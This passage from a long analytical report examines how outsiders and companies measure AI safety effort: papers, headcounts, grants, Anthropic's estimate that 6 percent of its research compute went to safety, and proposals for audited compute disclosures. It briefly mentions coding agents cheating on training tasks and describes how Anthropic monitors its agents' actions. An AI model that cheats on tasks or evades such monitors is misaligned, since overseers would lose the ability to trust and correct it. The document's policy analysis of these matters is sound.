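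OpenAI also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. These delays may have cost the company more than the monitoring did, but they aren't safety spending. They would affect safety's share of the total only through how OpenAI used the chips in the meantime.

### Whether crude targets are useful

The best argument for a target like a third is that a company is unlikely to meet it by accident. A company that spends 6 percent of its research budget on safety can't reach 33 percent through small changes in its plans. It has to make a large change, or reclassify so much work that outsiders might notice. A single public number is also easy for employees, reporters and legislators to remember. OpenAI's pledge shows why a number is useful, even though the compute apparently never arrived. Because the company had named one, Kahn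 could ask insiders whether the team had received the compute, and senators could ask the company. They would have had much less to ask about if OpenAI had only promised to take safety seriously.

Hinton argues that companies might accept a common requirement because it would be equally difficult for all of them. Under a voluntary pledge, the company making it gives up chips while its rivals keep theirs. But a common requirement would be equally difficult only if every company used the same definitions. A company with a lot of mixed-purpose training could meet it largely by reclassifying that training as safety research, while a competitor with separate safety and capability projects would have to move compute from capability to safety.

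The main argument against such targets is that they reward spending whether or not it improves safety. A company that had to use another $1.1 billion of compute for safety within a year might run large, uninformative experiments, particularly if it had too few researchers with good ideas. It would get almost no credit for cheap measures, such as the few sentences of instructions that sharply reduced cheating in Kouremetis's tests.

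Besides a spending target, Bengio and colleagues want developers to make safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks stay within acceptable limits. A regulator who reviews a safety case judges the result and can ignore the budget. But a safety case only covers a system that a company is about to build or release, so it doesn't ensure that anyone is working on problems that will matter in five years. A spending target might, if the money went to that work.

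A more precise target would avoid some of the trouble OpenAI's pledge caused, though someone outside the company would still have to verify it. For example, OpenAI could have promised 10 percent of all the compute it used each quarter for work on a published list of alignment topics. That would have set the schedule and scope, and the amount would have grown with the company. In the worked example, this comes to 4 units over four years, five times as much as 20 percent of the starting stock, even though the percentage is half as large.

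## Counting papers and staff instead of money

Outsiders can't check a spending pledge against a company's accounts or compute logs, so they mostly count papers and staff instead. Safety makes up about 2 percent of AI research in one count and 8 percent of this year's papers in another. A columnist estimated that about 3 percent of the staff at four companies work on safety.

### Papers at three conferences

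A count from July 2026 covers the 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, have accepted since 2019. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety (mainly misalignment and the risks of the most advanced models); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities.

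The model labeled 2,328 papers as safety, or 4.2 percent. The share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 1.5 percent in 2023 and 8.3 percent in 2026 (999 of 11,979 papers). The 2026 figure leaves out NeurIPS, which meets at the end of the year. Some of this growth may come from changes in vocabulary, since a 2019 paper on the same problem was less likely to mention alignment in its abstract. But even if half of the 2026 safety papers were mislabeled, the share would still be more than ten times the 2019 share.

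The dataset's compilers say the boundary between safety and the neighboring classes is fuzzy, and they publish the model's reasoning for every safety paper so that others can check it. Safety papers make up 4.2 percent of all accepted papers, and moving 558 papers into or out of the class changes that share by one percentage point. Interpretability is the largest safety topic, with 657 papers, but engineers also use it to fix ordinary bugs. Counting it as general research would lower the safety share to 3.0 percent, and also leaving out the 457 papers on alignment training would lower it to 2.2 percent. If 3 percent of all accepted papers were about fairness, counting them as safety would raise the share from 4.2 to 7.2 percent.

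The dataset also misses much safety research because it appears in preprints, reports and blog posts rather than at conferences. It has only nine papers on AI control, which aims to limit the damage a misaligned model could do, and five on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehavior.

### Georgetown's 2 percent

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses a much broader definition. It counts research on making AI systems work properly in real use while causing as little harm as possible. That includes research on explainability, undesired bias, resistance to malicious inputs and training for users. It normally leaves out privacy-preserving machine learning, abstract arguments about what fairness means, and the use of AI to detect cyber intrusions.

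To apply the definition to a large collection of articles, ETO's analysts first labeled a sample by hand. They then wrote rules based on keywords and other clues, kept the rules whose positive labels were correct at least 74 percent of the time, and used them to label more articles. They trained a classifier on the labels from the rules and ran it on every English-language AI article in the collection. One of the clues was an article's publication year, so the method may have produced some of the growth ETO found.

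In April 2024, Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported ETO's finding that safety made up 2 percent of AI research. The share was 5 percent for American authors and 1 percent for Chinese authors. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* described the field as growing fast but still "a drop in the bucket".

An update, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. The annual number grew by 312 percent, but safety's share of AI articles was still about 2 percent because other AI research grew too. The average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for all AI articles, so safety's share of citations would be about 3.5 percent. ETO warns that its classifier sometimes flags irrelevant articles and that the count omits unpublished work and articles available only in Chinese.

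Semafor also noted that ETO's parent center had received more than $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a lot of AI safety research. Such a funder might prefer a low number, which would support the case for more spending. But ETO's broad definition raises the number, so bias in that direction seems unlikely.

As a rough comparison, the conference dataset labels 215 of its 22,661 papers from 2019 to 2023 (0.9 percent) as safety. ETO's figure for nearly the same years is about twice as high, but ETO uses a broader definition and covers many more kinds of publication.

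### What companies publish

Neither count shows much about how a particular company divides its research. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) examined papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Their study, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, covered technical work on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. To qualify, a paper had to appear on a company's website or have a first author who worked there.

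They found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024, sorted them by hand using titles and abstracts, and had a language model check the results. An earlier version left out some relevant papers because of an error in their code. In the corrected version, 31 papers were about improving human feedback, 19 about interpretability, 10 about robustness and 9 about safety evaluations. The remaining 11 covered five smaller topics.

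The three definitions treat several common topics differently:

| Topic | ETO | Conference dataset | Delaney and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and fairness | Safety | Separate class | No category |
| Made-up facts | Probably safety | Separate class | Only if about honesty |
| Resistance to malicious inputs | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Training models to match human preferences | Safety | Safety | Safety |
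| AI policy | Usually excluded | Safety | Outside the review |

ETO would probably count a paper on keeping chatbots from approving paracetamol overdoses as safety research. In the conference dataset, it would more likely fall under truthfulness and reliability, and Delaney and colleagues would probably leave it out because the harm isn't large-scale.

All three definitions include training from human feedback, although it also improves the product. If Delaney and colleagues had treated that work as commercial, their total would have dropped from 80 papers to 49. They acknowledge in a footnote that "there is no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research".

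Their review doesn't give a safety share, because they didn't count the companies' other papers. A combined share for the three companies wouldn't be very informative, because Google DeepMind would largely determine it. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted 969 general AI papers from Google DeepMind, 64 from OpenAI and 62 from Anthropic.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) estimates a separate safety share for each company. It uses 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023. Google's Gemini 3 Flash used only the titles to estimate the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. An item counted as safety if its safety probability rounded up to one. A statistical model then estimated how each company's safety share had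 changed over time.

Anthropic's share had fallen, OpenAI's had risen, and Google DeepMind's had risen slightly. This was surprising, given Anthropic's reputation as the most safety-minded of the three. But the companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did, and fifty-nine posts over ten years is only about six a year, so the count can't reliably rank them.

Titles also leave out information that a model needs to classify papers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, for example, could be about preventing harm or improving accuracy. The main limitation the study acknowledges is that it counts every item equally, although an entry in a paper index takes less effort to publish than a post on a company's front page. The study suggests that Anthropic's share of safety research may not have changed, and that the company's product staff may simply have begun to publish more.

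The choice of website may matter even more. One reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which the study had missed, and listed 15 examples compiled by a language model. If half of the 86 posts in the sample were about safety, adding those 15 would raise the share from 50 to 57 percent. The decline might also disappear if most of the missing posts were recent.

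### How secrecy changes the share

Another reader's more basic objection was that the companies don't publish most of their work on making language models more capable, because competitors could use it. They publish a larger share of their safety results, which are often less valuable to competitors and good for a company's reputation.

Let *s* be the true safety share of a company's projects, *p* the fraction of safety projects it publishes, and *q* the fraction of other projects it publishes. The safety share of its public output is then

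*sp* / (*sp* + (1 − *s*)*q*)

Safety's share of a company's publications matches its share of the company's projects only if the company publishes safety projects and other projects at the same rate. Suppose a company completes 100 projects, 10 of them about safety, and publishes 8 of the safety projects and 9 of the other 90. Safety makes up 10 percent of its projects but 8 of its 17 publications, or 47 percent.

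A company can also appear more committed to safety because it withholds more of its other research. If the same company had published 27 of its other projects the year before, its public safety share would have been 23 percent that year and would since have doubled, even though its research hadn't changed. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* found some evidence that companies and universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep drop at Google DeepMind. A rising safety share at Google DeepMind could therefore be partly due to publishing less of its other research.

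Google DeepMind is also hard to compare with the other two because it does a lot of scientific research unrelated to its Gemini models. It can publish that research without helping rivals build better chatbots, and those papers lower the share of its public output that is about safety. The same reader argued that the important figure is how much of the work on the most advanced language models goes to safety, and that it can't be measured from public output because so little of that work is public.

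Safety work can go unpublished too. Delaney and colleagues note that a paper on resisting attacks might help attackers, and that a method which makes models both safer and more capable might help competitors. Sometimes researchers don't want to spend weeks writing a paper. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* relays complaints from safety researchers at Google DeepMind that they had more trouble getting permission to publish. If the company in the example published 1 of its 10 safety projects and 27 of its other 90, safety would make up less than 4 percent of its published work.

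For language models, the first effect is probably stronger, because capability research is usually worth more to a competitor. But outsiders can't correct for either effect without knowing how much a company holds back. Delaney and colleagues tried to compensate by considering which safety topics would help a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. Interpretability research, for instance, is fairly safe to publish, so it may be overrepresented in published papers compared with research on defenses against attacks.

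### Counting people

A headcount can include staff who never publish. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (March 2026), the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson made what she called a rough estimate of how AI companies divide their staff. She wrote that the people focused on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an anonymous website's summary of the column, reports about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 percent. It puts about 200 of the safety staff at OpenAI and only two or three at xAI, so the average hides large differences. According to the summary, the column also left "safety" undefined. The total could change substantially depending on whether it includes alignment research, attacking a model to find its weaknesses, dealing with abusive users,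 or working on policy.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists 15 full-time-equivalent technical safety researchers at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic, plus 10 people working on governance at OpenAI and 10 at Google DeepMind. OpenAI's total of 25 is an eighth of the 200 in Mentat's summary a year later. The company may have hired more safety staff in the meantime, but most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of who counts as safety staff.

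The 2025 count includes teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. Its compiler looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and research output, then made what they called an intuitive guess. One commenter thought Google DeepMind's team already had more than 40 people. Another noticed that later versions kept raising the figures for earlier years and suggested that the latest count might need to be 50 to 100 percent higher. The compiler replied that some of those increases came from adding organizations and from a simpler model that used each organization's current staff number for every past year.

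Full-time equivalents are meant to account for people who divide their time. Ten engineers who each spend 30% of their time on safety are equivalent to three full-time researchers. But an outsider who goes by job titles will count either zero or ten, depending on whether those titles mention safety. The 2025 count mostly leaves such people out, and its compiler acknowledged that they might add a lot to the total.

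Job titles can also mislead when someone has a safety role. A safety engineer might spend the year reducing needless refusals, which customers would see as a product improvement, while a research engineer who builds training tasks for coding agents might spend months making it harder for the agents to cheat. In an interview that Semafor quotes, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety would eventually be "mostly what we think about" and that more and more of the company was already thinking about it. If taken literally, this would make nearly everyone at OpenAI part of the safety staff.

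Headcounts can still show large changes within one group. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left by August 2024. That is a serious loss of expertise, even if OpenAI had other safety staff whom the researcher didn't count.

Safety's share of staff also depends on whether the total includes all employees or only researchers. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) report in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that sales and related jobs made up 31 percent of openings at Anthropic and 28 percent at OpenAI in early March 2026, up from 17 and 18 percent a year earlier. Research made up 12 and 7 percent. Openings don't show current staff, since one listing can lead to ten hires or none. But if companies fill them in roughly these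 proportions, safety's share of all staff will fall even if its share of research staff stays the same. A company with 100 safety researchers among 1,000 researchers and 4,000 employees has a safety share of 10 percent of researchers and 2.5 percent of employees. If it hires 1,000 salespeople, safety's share of employees falls to 2 percent while its share of researchers stays at 10 percent.

### From staff to money

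One way to estimate safety spending is to multiply the number of safety staff by their cost. A 2023 overview of AI safety funding did this for four companies, assuming 5 to 20 safety staff each at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, 10 to 40 at Anthropic, and 5 to 15 at Conjecture, a smaller company. It doubled their typical salaries to cover benefits, offices, compute and other costs. The total came to about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

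This method can badly underestimate spending on compute, as the overview acknowledged. The overview assumed a total cost of $600,000 per safety employee at OpenAI, but the compute that OpenAI pledged in 2023 may have been worth about $10 million a year for each member of the Superalignment team, roughly seventeen times as much. The team apparently received little of that compute, so a good estimate would have required knowing how much it used.

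Spending outside companies is easier to trace, because several foundations publish their grants. Open Philanthropy was the largest of these funders in the 2023 overview, with about $73 million for AI safety in 2022. Anthropic later estimated that 6 percent of its research compute went to safety, a share that would have cost more than three times that amount in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gets most of its money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $7 million in 2022. The FTX Future Fund announced about $32 million of safety grants that year, but it closed when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt, and some of the money may never have arrived.

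Even published grants are easy to miscount. The Long-Term Future Fund got about 40 percent of its 2022 funding from Open Philanthropy, so adding up both organizations' grants would count some of the money twice. The US National Science Foundation's $20 million safety program for 2023 and 2024 also included $5 million from Open Philanthropy. Multi-year grants distort annual figures too. Open Philanthropy's $11 million grant to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, for example, appears under 2021 but covers five years.

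These totals use a narrow definition of safety. The overview included only research on reducing risks from advanced AI, such as human extinction, and left out fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs. This was partly because its compiler considered research on advanced AI risks more important and more neglected. A narrow definition also helps a donor see which work lacks money. If the total included every university project on reliable or fair AI, a field with few funders might look well funded.

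But a narrow definition can leave out most of the relevant work. The overview's estimates for safety research at universities ranged from $220,000 to $64 million a year. The low figure includes only academics connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and that supports much of the research on extreme AI risks. The high figure also includes other academics. The overview's final estimate was about $1 million a year, plus $10 million from the National Science Foundation. It also cited a much higher estimate, that academia contributes roughly as much as the effective altruism movement, on the grounds that universities do so much research on transparency, robustness and similar topics that even a small fraction of its value would be large.

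The conference dataset gives some support to the higher estimate. Its compilers searched about 2,300 safety papers for links to a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders. They confirmed a link for only about 600, and for 150 of the 954 papers available from 2026. The search probably missed some links, since it checked only the first page and the start of the acknowledgments. Still, most authors seem to work outside the organizations and grant programs that the funding totals cover, and their universities and governments may pay for the research without calling it AI safety.

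## Anthropic's estimate that 6 percent of its research compute went to safety

A company can measure its own compute with much less guesswork than counting papers and staff involves. Anthropic did this for the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, and reported on September 17 that about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development had gone to safety research.

Anthropic released the 6 percent estimate days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to slow down together. It also released measurements of how much of its AI research is done by AI and how well it oversees its AI agents. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, the company said that "compute is among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" and could therefore matter a great deal in a coordinated slowdown.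 Anthropic discussed reserving compute for safety and limiting how much compute AI research agents can use, but didn't cap its own total compute.

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or about $760 million a week. In the first half of the year, 73 percent of such spending went to something other than serving paying customers. If research took that same share in the third quarter, safety's 6 percent would have cost about $33 million for the week. The true amount was probably lower, because spending was still growing in July and the 73 percent includes spending on free users.

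### How Anthropic sorted the work

Anthropic called its estimate conservative for two reasons, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The company didn't count work that improved both capability and safety as safety research, and it left out the separate compute it used for safeguard classifiers.

Press reports don't explain how Anthropic applied the first rule. It may have sorted compute by team or by individual job. If it sorted by team, everything an interpretability group ran would count as safety, including a few days spent helping engineers fix a product. Sorting by job would exclude that work, but someone would have to judge the purpose of a huge number of jobs. The reports also don't mention whether Anthropic counted chip-hours or money.

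More is known about how the company measured AI's part in its research. It collected about 15,000 model development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Its model Claude then investigated how staff and AI systems carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated how much of the work AI did. By this measure, Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

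A company could sort compute in a similar way, by labeling each kind of task by purpose and matching the tasks to its compute logs. It's unclear whether Anthropic did this. If it did, Claude may have decided which research counted as safety, and someone would need to check Claude's labels against those of people who know the projects.

### The disputed 12 percent

Anthropic also published a figure of about 12 percent, but news reports disagree about what it measures. According to IT之家, safety research received 12 percent of the compute used for AI-driven research, which AI systems carry out themselves. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research for all purposes received 12 percent of total research compute.

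Suppose Anthropic used 1,000 units of research compute, 60 of them for safety. If IT之家 is right and AI-driven research used 250 units, 30 of those went to safety, and the other 30 safety units came from the remaining 750. Safety's share would then be 12 percent of AI-driven research, three times its 4 percent share of the rest. If EconoTimes is right, AI-driven research used 120 units, and the figure gives no information about how many of them went to safety.

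IT之家's report came out within a day of Anthropic's publication and is much more detailed than EconoTimes'. But EconoTimes' version fits the two policies Anthropic discussed, since to limit the compute its AI research agents use, a company must first know how much that is. Neither report quotes the sentence in question, so it would be a mistake to cite 12 percent as a safety share. Both reports agree on the 6 percent figure.

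### How much the sorting rules matter

The estimate probably depends most on how mixed-purpose work is counted. Suppose such work took 15 percent of Anthropic's research compute (an invented figure), in addition to the 6 percent for safety alone. The safety share would be 6 percent if all the mixed work counted as capability, as it did in Anthropic's estimate, and 21 percent if it all counted as safety. A rule that divided the mixed work between the two would give a figure in between.

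The range depends entirely on how much mixed work there is. If mixed work took 5 percent of research compute, the safety share would be between 6 and 11 percent, and the choice of rule would matter much less. Anthropic would reach the third that Bengio, Hinton and others called for only if it spent at least 27 percent of its research compute on mixed work and counted all of it as safety. That is possible for a company that does a lot of post-training. If Anthropic published the size of the mixed category, readers could calculate both ends of the range without accepting its rule.

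Leaving out safeguard classifiers also lowers the figure. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example compute report in which capability research takes 64 percent of a company's compute, other research 4 percent and safeguard classifiers 4 percent. The other research, which includes safety, is 4 of the 68 points for research, or 5.9 percent. Counting the classifiers as safety work raises the share to 8 of the resulting 72 points, or 11.1 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but a company's classifiers could plausibly use as much compute as its safety research.

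The two choices can be combined. For every 100 units of research compute, suppose that Anthropic used 6 for safety, 15 for mixed work, and another 6 outside research for classifiers:

| Treatment of mixed-purpose work | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| All counts as capability | 6.0 percent | 11.3 percent |
| Half counts as safety | 13.5 percent | 18.4 percent |
| All counts as safety | 21.0 percent | 25.5 percent |

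Anthropic's rules produce the lowest number in the table. The right-hand column is no longer a share of research compute because it includes running classifiers for customers, which isn't research.

It's also unclear from the reports whether the 6 percent includes any of the compute used to monitor Anthropic's own agents. IT之家 reports that one system checks the agents' actions before they take effect, and that it blocked about 0.002 percent of more than a billion decisions in August. Another reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly the 50 most urgent go to a person. At OpenAI, monitoring the riskiest work added about a fifth to the compute that work used, so the amount Anthropic uses may not be trivial.

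Even with these omissions, 6 percent could be too high. The estimate is conservative only if the work Anthropic counted as safety had no other purpose. If a third of that work also improved capability, applying Anthropic's own rule strictly would lower the share to 4 percent. The people sorting the work may not yet know about its capability benefits. In 2017, for example, a company could have honestly classified training from human feedback as pure safety research.

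### One week of compute

Because the estimate covers a single week, it could be higher or lower than the usual share. Suppose a company normally uses 100 units of research compute a week, including 50 for one large training run and 6 for safety. If the run ends and the company uses those chips to serve customers the next week, research compute falls to 50 units and the safety share rises to 12 percent, even though safety research still uses 6 units. The share could also fall in a week when the safety team is waiting for a new model to test.

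There is no sign that Anthropic chose a flattering week. But a company could pick a week afterward because safety's share of compute was high, or schedule safety experiments for a week it had announced beforehand. Averaging over a quarter would mostly avoid both problems and would take little extra work once the sorting system existed.

### Compute and effort

Anthropic cautioned that the compute share doesn't directly measure its total safety effort, because safety research usually needs much less compute than training the most advanced models. OpenAI's influential InstructGPT project, for example, would have looked negligible if judged by compute alone.

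The share can also fall because safety researchers use compute more efficiently. If Anthropic's safety team found a way to run the same experiments with half the compute, and capability researchers used the rest, the safety share would drop from 6 to 3 percent. A company that had promised to keep the share at 6 percent would have a reason not to look for such savings, unless it had more safety experiments worth running.

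The 6 percent estimate also leaves out staff time, but including it might not change the figure much. Suppose a research budget has $6 for compute and $1 for staff, roughly the proportions of Anthropic's spending in the third quarter. If safety gets 6 percent of the compute and 20 percent of the staff, it receives 36 cents plus 20 cents, or 8 percent of the $7 total. In that case, leaving out staff would be a serious problem for using the compute share to measure how much attention a company gives to safety, but a smaller one for using it to measure cost.

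### Why count doubtful work as capability

Anthropic's treatment of mixed work makes more sense for slowing AI development than for judging the company's commitment to safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, take a similar approach because they want to limit the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. If a regulator wrongly counts a harmless project as capability work, the company has less compute left under the limit. If the regulator wrongly exempts a project that speeds up AI development, the limit doesn't restrict that project, and companies will try to disguise more of their work in the same way. Westover and Sheffield think the boundary is too fuzzy for anyone to sort every project correctly, so they would rather count some harmless projects as capability work than exempt projects that speed up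 development.

Projects that use little compute are also considered negligible. This is reasonable for a limit on compute, because misclassifying a tiny experiment hardly affects the total. But a small experiment that reveals a dangerous flaw may matter a lot to someone who wants to know whether a company takes safety seriously. That person would need the mixed category reported separately, along with information about staff and results.

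### Reactions and other companies' figures

The 6 percent estimate seems to have attracted little discussion. IT之家 put Claude's 26 percent share of research work in its headline and mentioned the compute figures near the end. EconoTimes published a short article on the safety share more than five weeks after Anthropic's announcement. The broader idea that companies should report how they use compute has drawn more interest. In November, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposed that companies make such reports regularly and have outside auditors verify them.

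It isn't clear whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or any other large developer has published a comparable safety share. OpenAI's two 20 percent figures, one for its 2023 pledge and one for monitoring, don't measure the share of its research compute that went to safety.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published comparable data on a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after its first large training run. Lower loss is better. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5. He suggested that companies set limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Anthropic's chief science officer replied with its own loss curve on December 4 (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*),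 and remarked that labs rarely share this kind of data.

A company can measure loss without deciding whether any of its work is for safety. But loss measures only what the first stage of training achieved. It leaves out the later reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, and also to be honest and harmless. Safety and general development are hardest to separate in that later training. Loss also can't show whether a company has neglected safety research.

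### A company classifying its own work

Anthropic's estimate is good evidence that a company can separate safety compute from the rest, at least roughly. The company's financial accounts don't make this separation, but it still produced a figure for a particular week. To do so, it only had to assign each mixed project to one category, without working out how much of the project was for safety. The result is also unflattering, and a company that only wanted good publicity could have counted mixed work as safety and perhaps reported a figure two or three times as high.

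A more skeptical reading is that the 6 percent partly reflects Anthropic's own judgment about what counts as safety, since Anthropic wrote the rule, applied it and chose what to publish. A low first figure can also help a company by making later increases look larger. Anthropic wrote that it would expect its numbers to shift if developers coordinated on a slowdown. If the safety share later rose to 15 percent, outsiders would need to know whether Anthropic had moved compute to safety or only reclassified some of its mixed work.

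Keeping the rule fixed would help, but some changes in the safety share would still be hard to interpret. Suppose safety researchers develop a method that works so well that Anthropic makes it part of the main training run for its next model. The company would then count the method's compute as capability, because it belongs to a mixed project, and the research's success would lower the reported safety share.

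The estimate shows that research compute can be sorted into safety and other work, but the 6 percent figure depends on a sorting rule that another company might not choose. Two companies using the same rule could still disagree about whether a project has any capability benefit. An outsider can verify how many chips a job used, but has to understand the research to judge what the job was for.

Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, and to have them monitor measurements like these. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research, shows one difficulty they may face. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,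 saying this protected confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Evaluators who checked the safety share might likewise see the details of a mixed project, disagree with Anthropic about its purpose, and be unable to tell the public why.

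## Proposals for audited compute reports and a rule for sorting the work

Outside evaluators could check a company's compute shares more easily if every company kept the same records and sorted them by the same rule. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposed a system for this, based on reports it calls verified compute allocation disclosures. The group's members want to "pace" AI, which means delaying when AI systems reach a given level of capability. Lifland argues that nearly every way of pacing AI depends on knowing what companies use their chips for, because a company could otherwise use unmonitored chips to break the rules. A week later Larsen and Dean described how a company could produce the reports.

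The reports are mainly meant to measure capability research, since that is what the group wants to limit. Safety research appears mostly in the remainder.

### From a job log to a public report

The company would first log every job that runs on its chips. For a research job, the log would record its owner, its code and data, and which chips it used and when. For a job in which a trained model does work for customers or staff, the log would record the model, the amount of text processed, and whether any of the output is later used in training. It would also include a transcript, unless the company has agreed not to store that user's data.

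AI agents complicate the log because they can start jobs themselves. Larsen and Dean therefore propose that the company link each job to the agent or process that started it. If a safety researcher asks an agent to study deception and the agent runs forty experiments, a reviewer could trace all forty back to the request.

Next, the company would convert its chip-hours into one unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, which can change the safety share considerably. If a company gives its safety team 100,000 hours on old chips and everyone else 900,000 hours on chips three times as fast, the safety team gets 10 percent of the hours but only 3.6 percent of the computation. OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly got most of its compute on the company's oldest cluster, so its share would have looked larger in raw hours than in converted ones. The company would publish its conversion ratios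 so that outsiders could check them.

AI systems and staff would then sort the jobs. Any job that improves capability would count as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Anthropic made the same choice for its 6 percent estimate. Larsen and Dean say the main kinds of capability work are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company for any of these purposes.

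Moonshot's removal of hacking material from its training data would be hard to classify. Data filtering is on the list, but this filtering made the model less capable. Larsen and Dean admit that a precise definition is difficult, but they don't consider the exact wording very important as long as a company can't use compute from outside the capability category to make large capability gains.

The company would also estimate how much compute was idle because machines were spare, broken or not yet in service. It would then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, conversion ratios, estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. Continuous reporting would prevent a company from reporting only a flattering week.

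Each report would also describe about 30 projects from outside the capability category. The company would choose them at random, giving larger projects a higher chance of selection. An independent auditor would verify the report.

### What the example report shows

Larsen and Dean illustrate the idea with two invented reports, one for a company that isn't pacing and one for the same company after it has moved compute away from capability research. The figures are percentages of all its compute:

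| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19 | 51 |
| Customer use that the company later trains on | 2 | 1 |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4 | 11 |
| Capability research | 64 | 19 |
| Other research | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |

The first column adds up to 100 only if the 2 percent is separate from the 19 percent. The 2 percent also counts toward capability, because the company uses those conversations to improve its models, which brings the capability total to 66 percent. In the second column, the 1 percent is the capability total of 20 percent minus the 19 percent for capability research.

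Before the change, other research makes up 5.9 percent of research compute, close to Anthropic's real figure. Adding the classifiers brings safety-related compute to 8 percent of the total, or 8.6 percent of the compute in use.

The true safety share could be higher or lower than 5.9 percent, because "other research" covers any research with minimal effects on capability. It could include work on a product feature unrelated to safety, and it leaves out any safety work that makes models more capable.

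After the change, other research is 11 of 30 points, or 37 percent of research compute, which is more than the third that Bengio, Hinton and others called for. Its share has grown about sixfold, but its compute has grown only 2.75 times, from 4 to 11 points. If capability research had stayed at 64 points, the same increase would have raised the share to only 15 percent. Most of the improvement comes from doing less capability research, which is what the authors want, but the increase from 4 to 11 points is a better measure of how much more safety research gets done.

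### A rule for "capabilities activities"

Westover and Sheffield published a more detailed definition of "capabilities activities" on the same day as Larsen and Dean's proposal, and Larsen had commented on a draft of it. They wanted the definition to meet three requirements. First, restricting compute for these activities should slow AI progress substantially. Second, the restriction should still do so when companies change or redescribe their work to avoid the label. Third, the definition should be simple enough that reasonable experts mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capability.

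A simple rule that counts everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all three requirements. No one could evade it by relabeling work, and experts would not disagree about how to apply it. Westover and Sheffield prefer a more complicated rule because exempting some work lets companies use the rest of their compute to improve safety, and because serving outside users spreads both power and information about what the models can do.

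Their exemptions include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". The word "narrow" matters because exempting all safety work would also exempt most of the mixed-purpose projects. Training a filter to recognize requests for nerve agents would probably qualify for the safety exemption, but training from human feedback probably wouldn't. A billing tool for hospitals would presumably be narrow product development, but teaching the main model to reason better about medicine probably wouldn't be. If the exemptions prove too hard to judge, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping one or both, which would bring the rule closer to counting everything.

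The rule counts doubtful work as capability, since wrongly exempting it would defeat the limit. Reviewers can also ignore jobs that use very little compute, which makes the sorting much easier. If a company runs 1,000 jobs and ten of them use 90 percent of the compute, a reviewer can classify that 90 percent by examining only those ten. Misclassifying a fifth of the remaining compute would put only 2 percent of the total in the wrong category, while misclassifying one of the ten large jobs would put about 9 percent there. The reviewer would have to add up related jobs first, since a large project may consist of hundreds of small ones.

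Westover and Sheffield acknowledge that the rule can't perfectly predict whether an activity will improve capability. It can still work, just as the OECD's rule for drug trials works without settling what research is. Reviewers need to agree on what a project does, which they can see in its code and data, and on how the rule applies to that kind of project.

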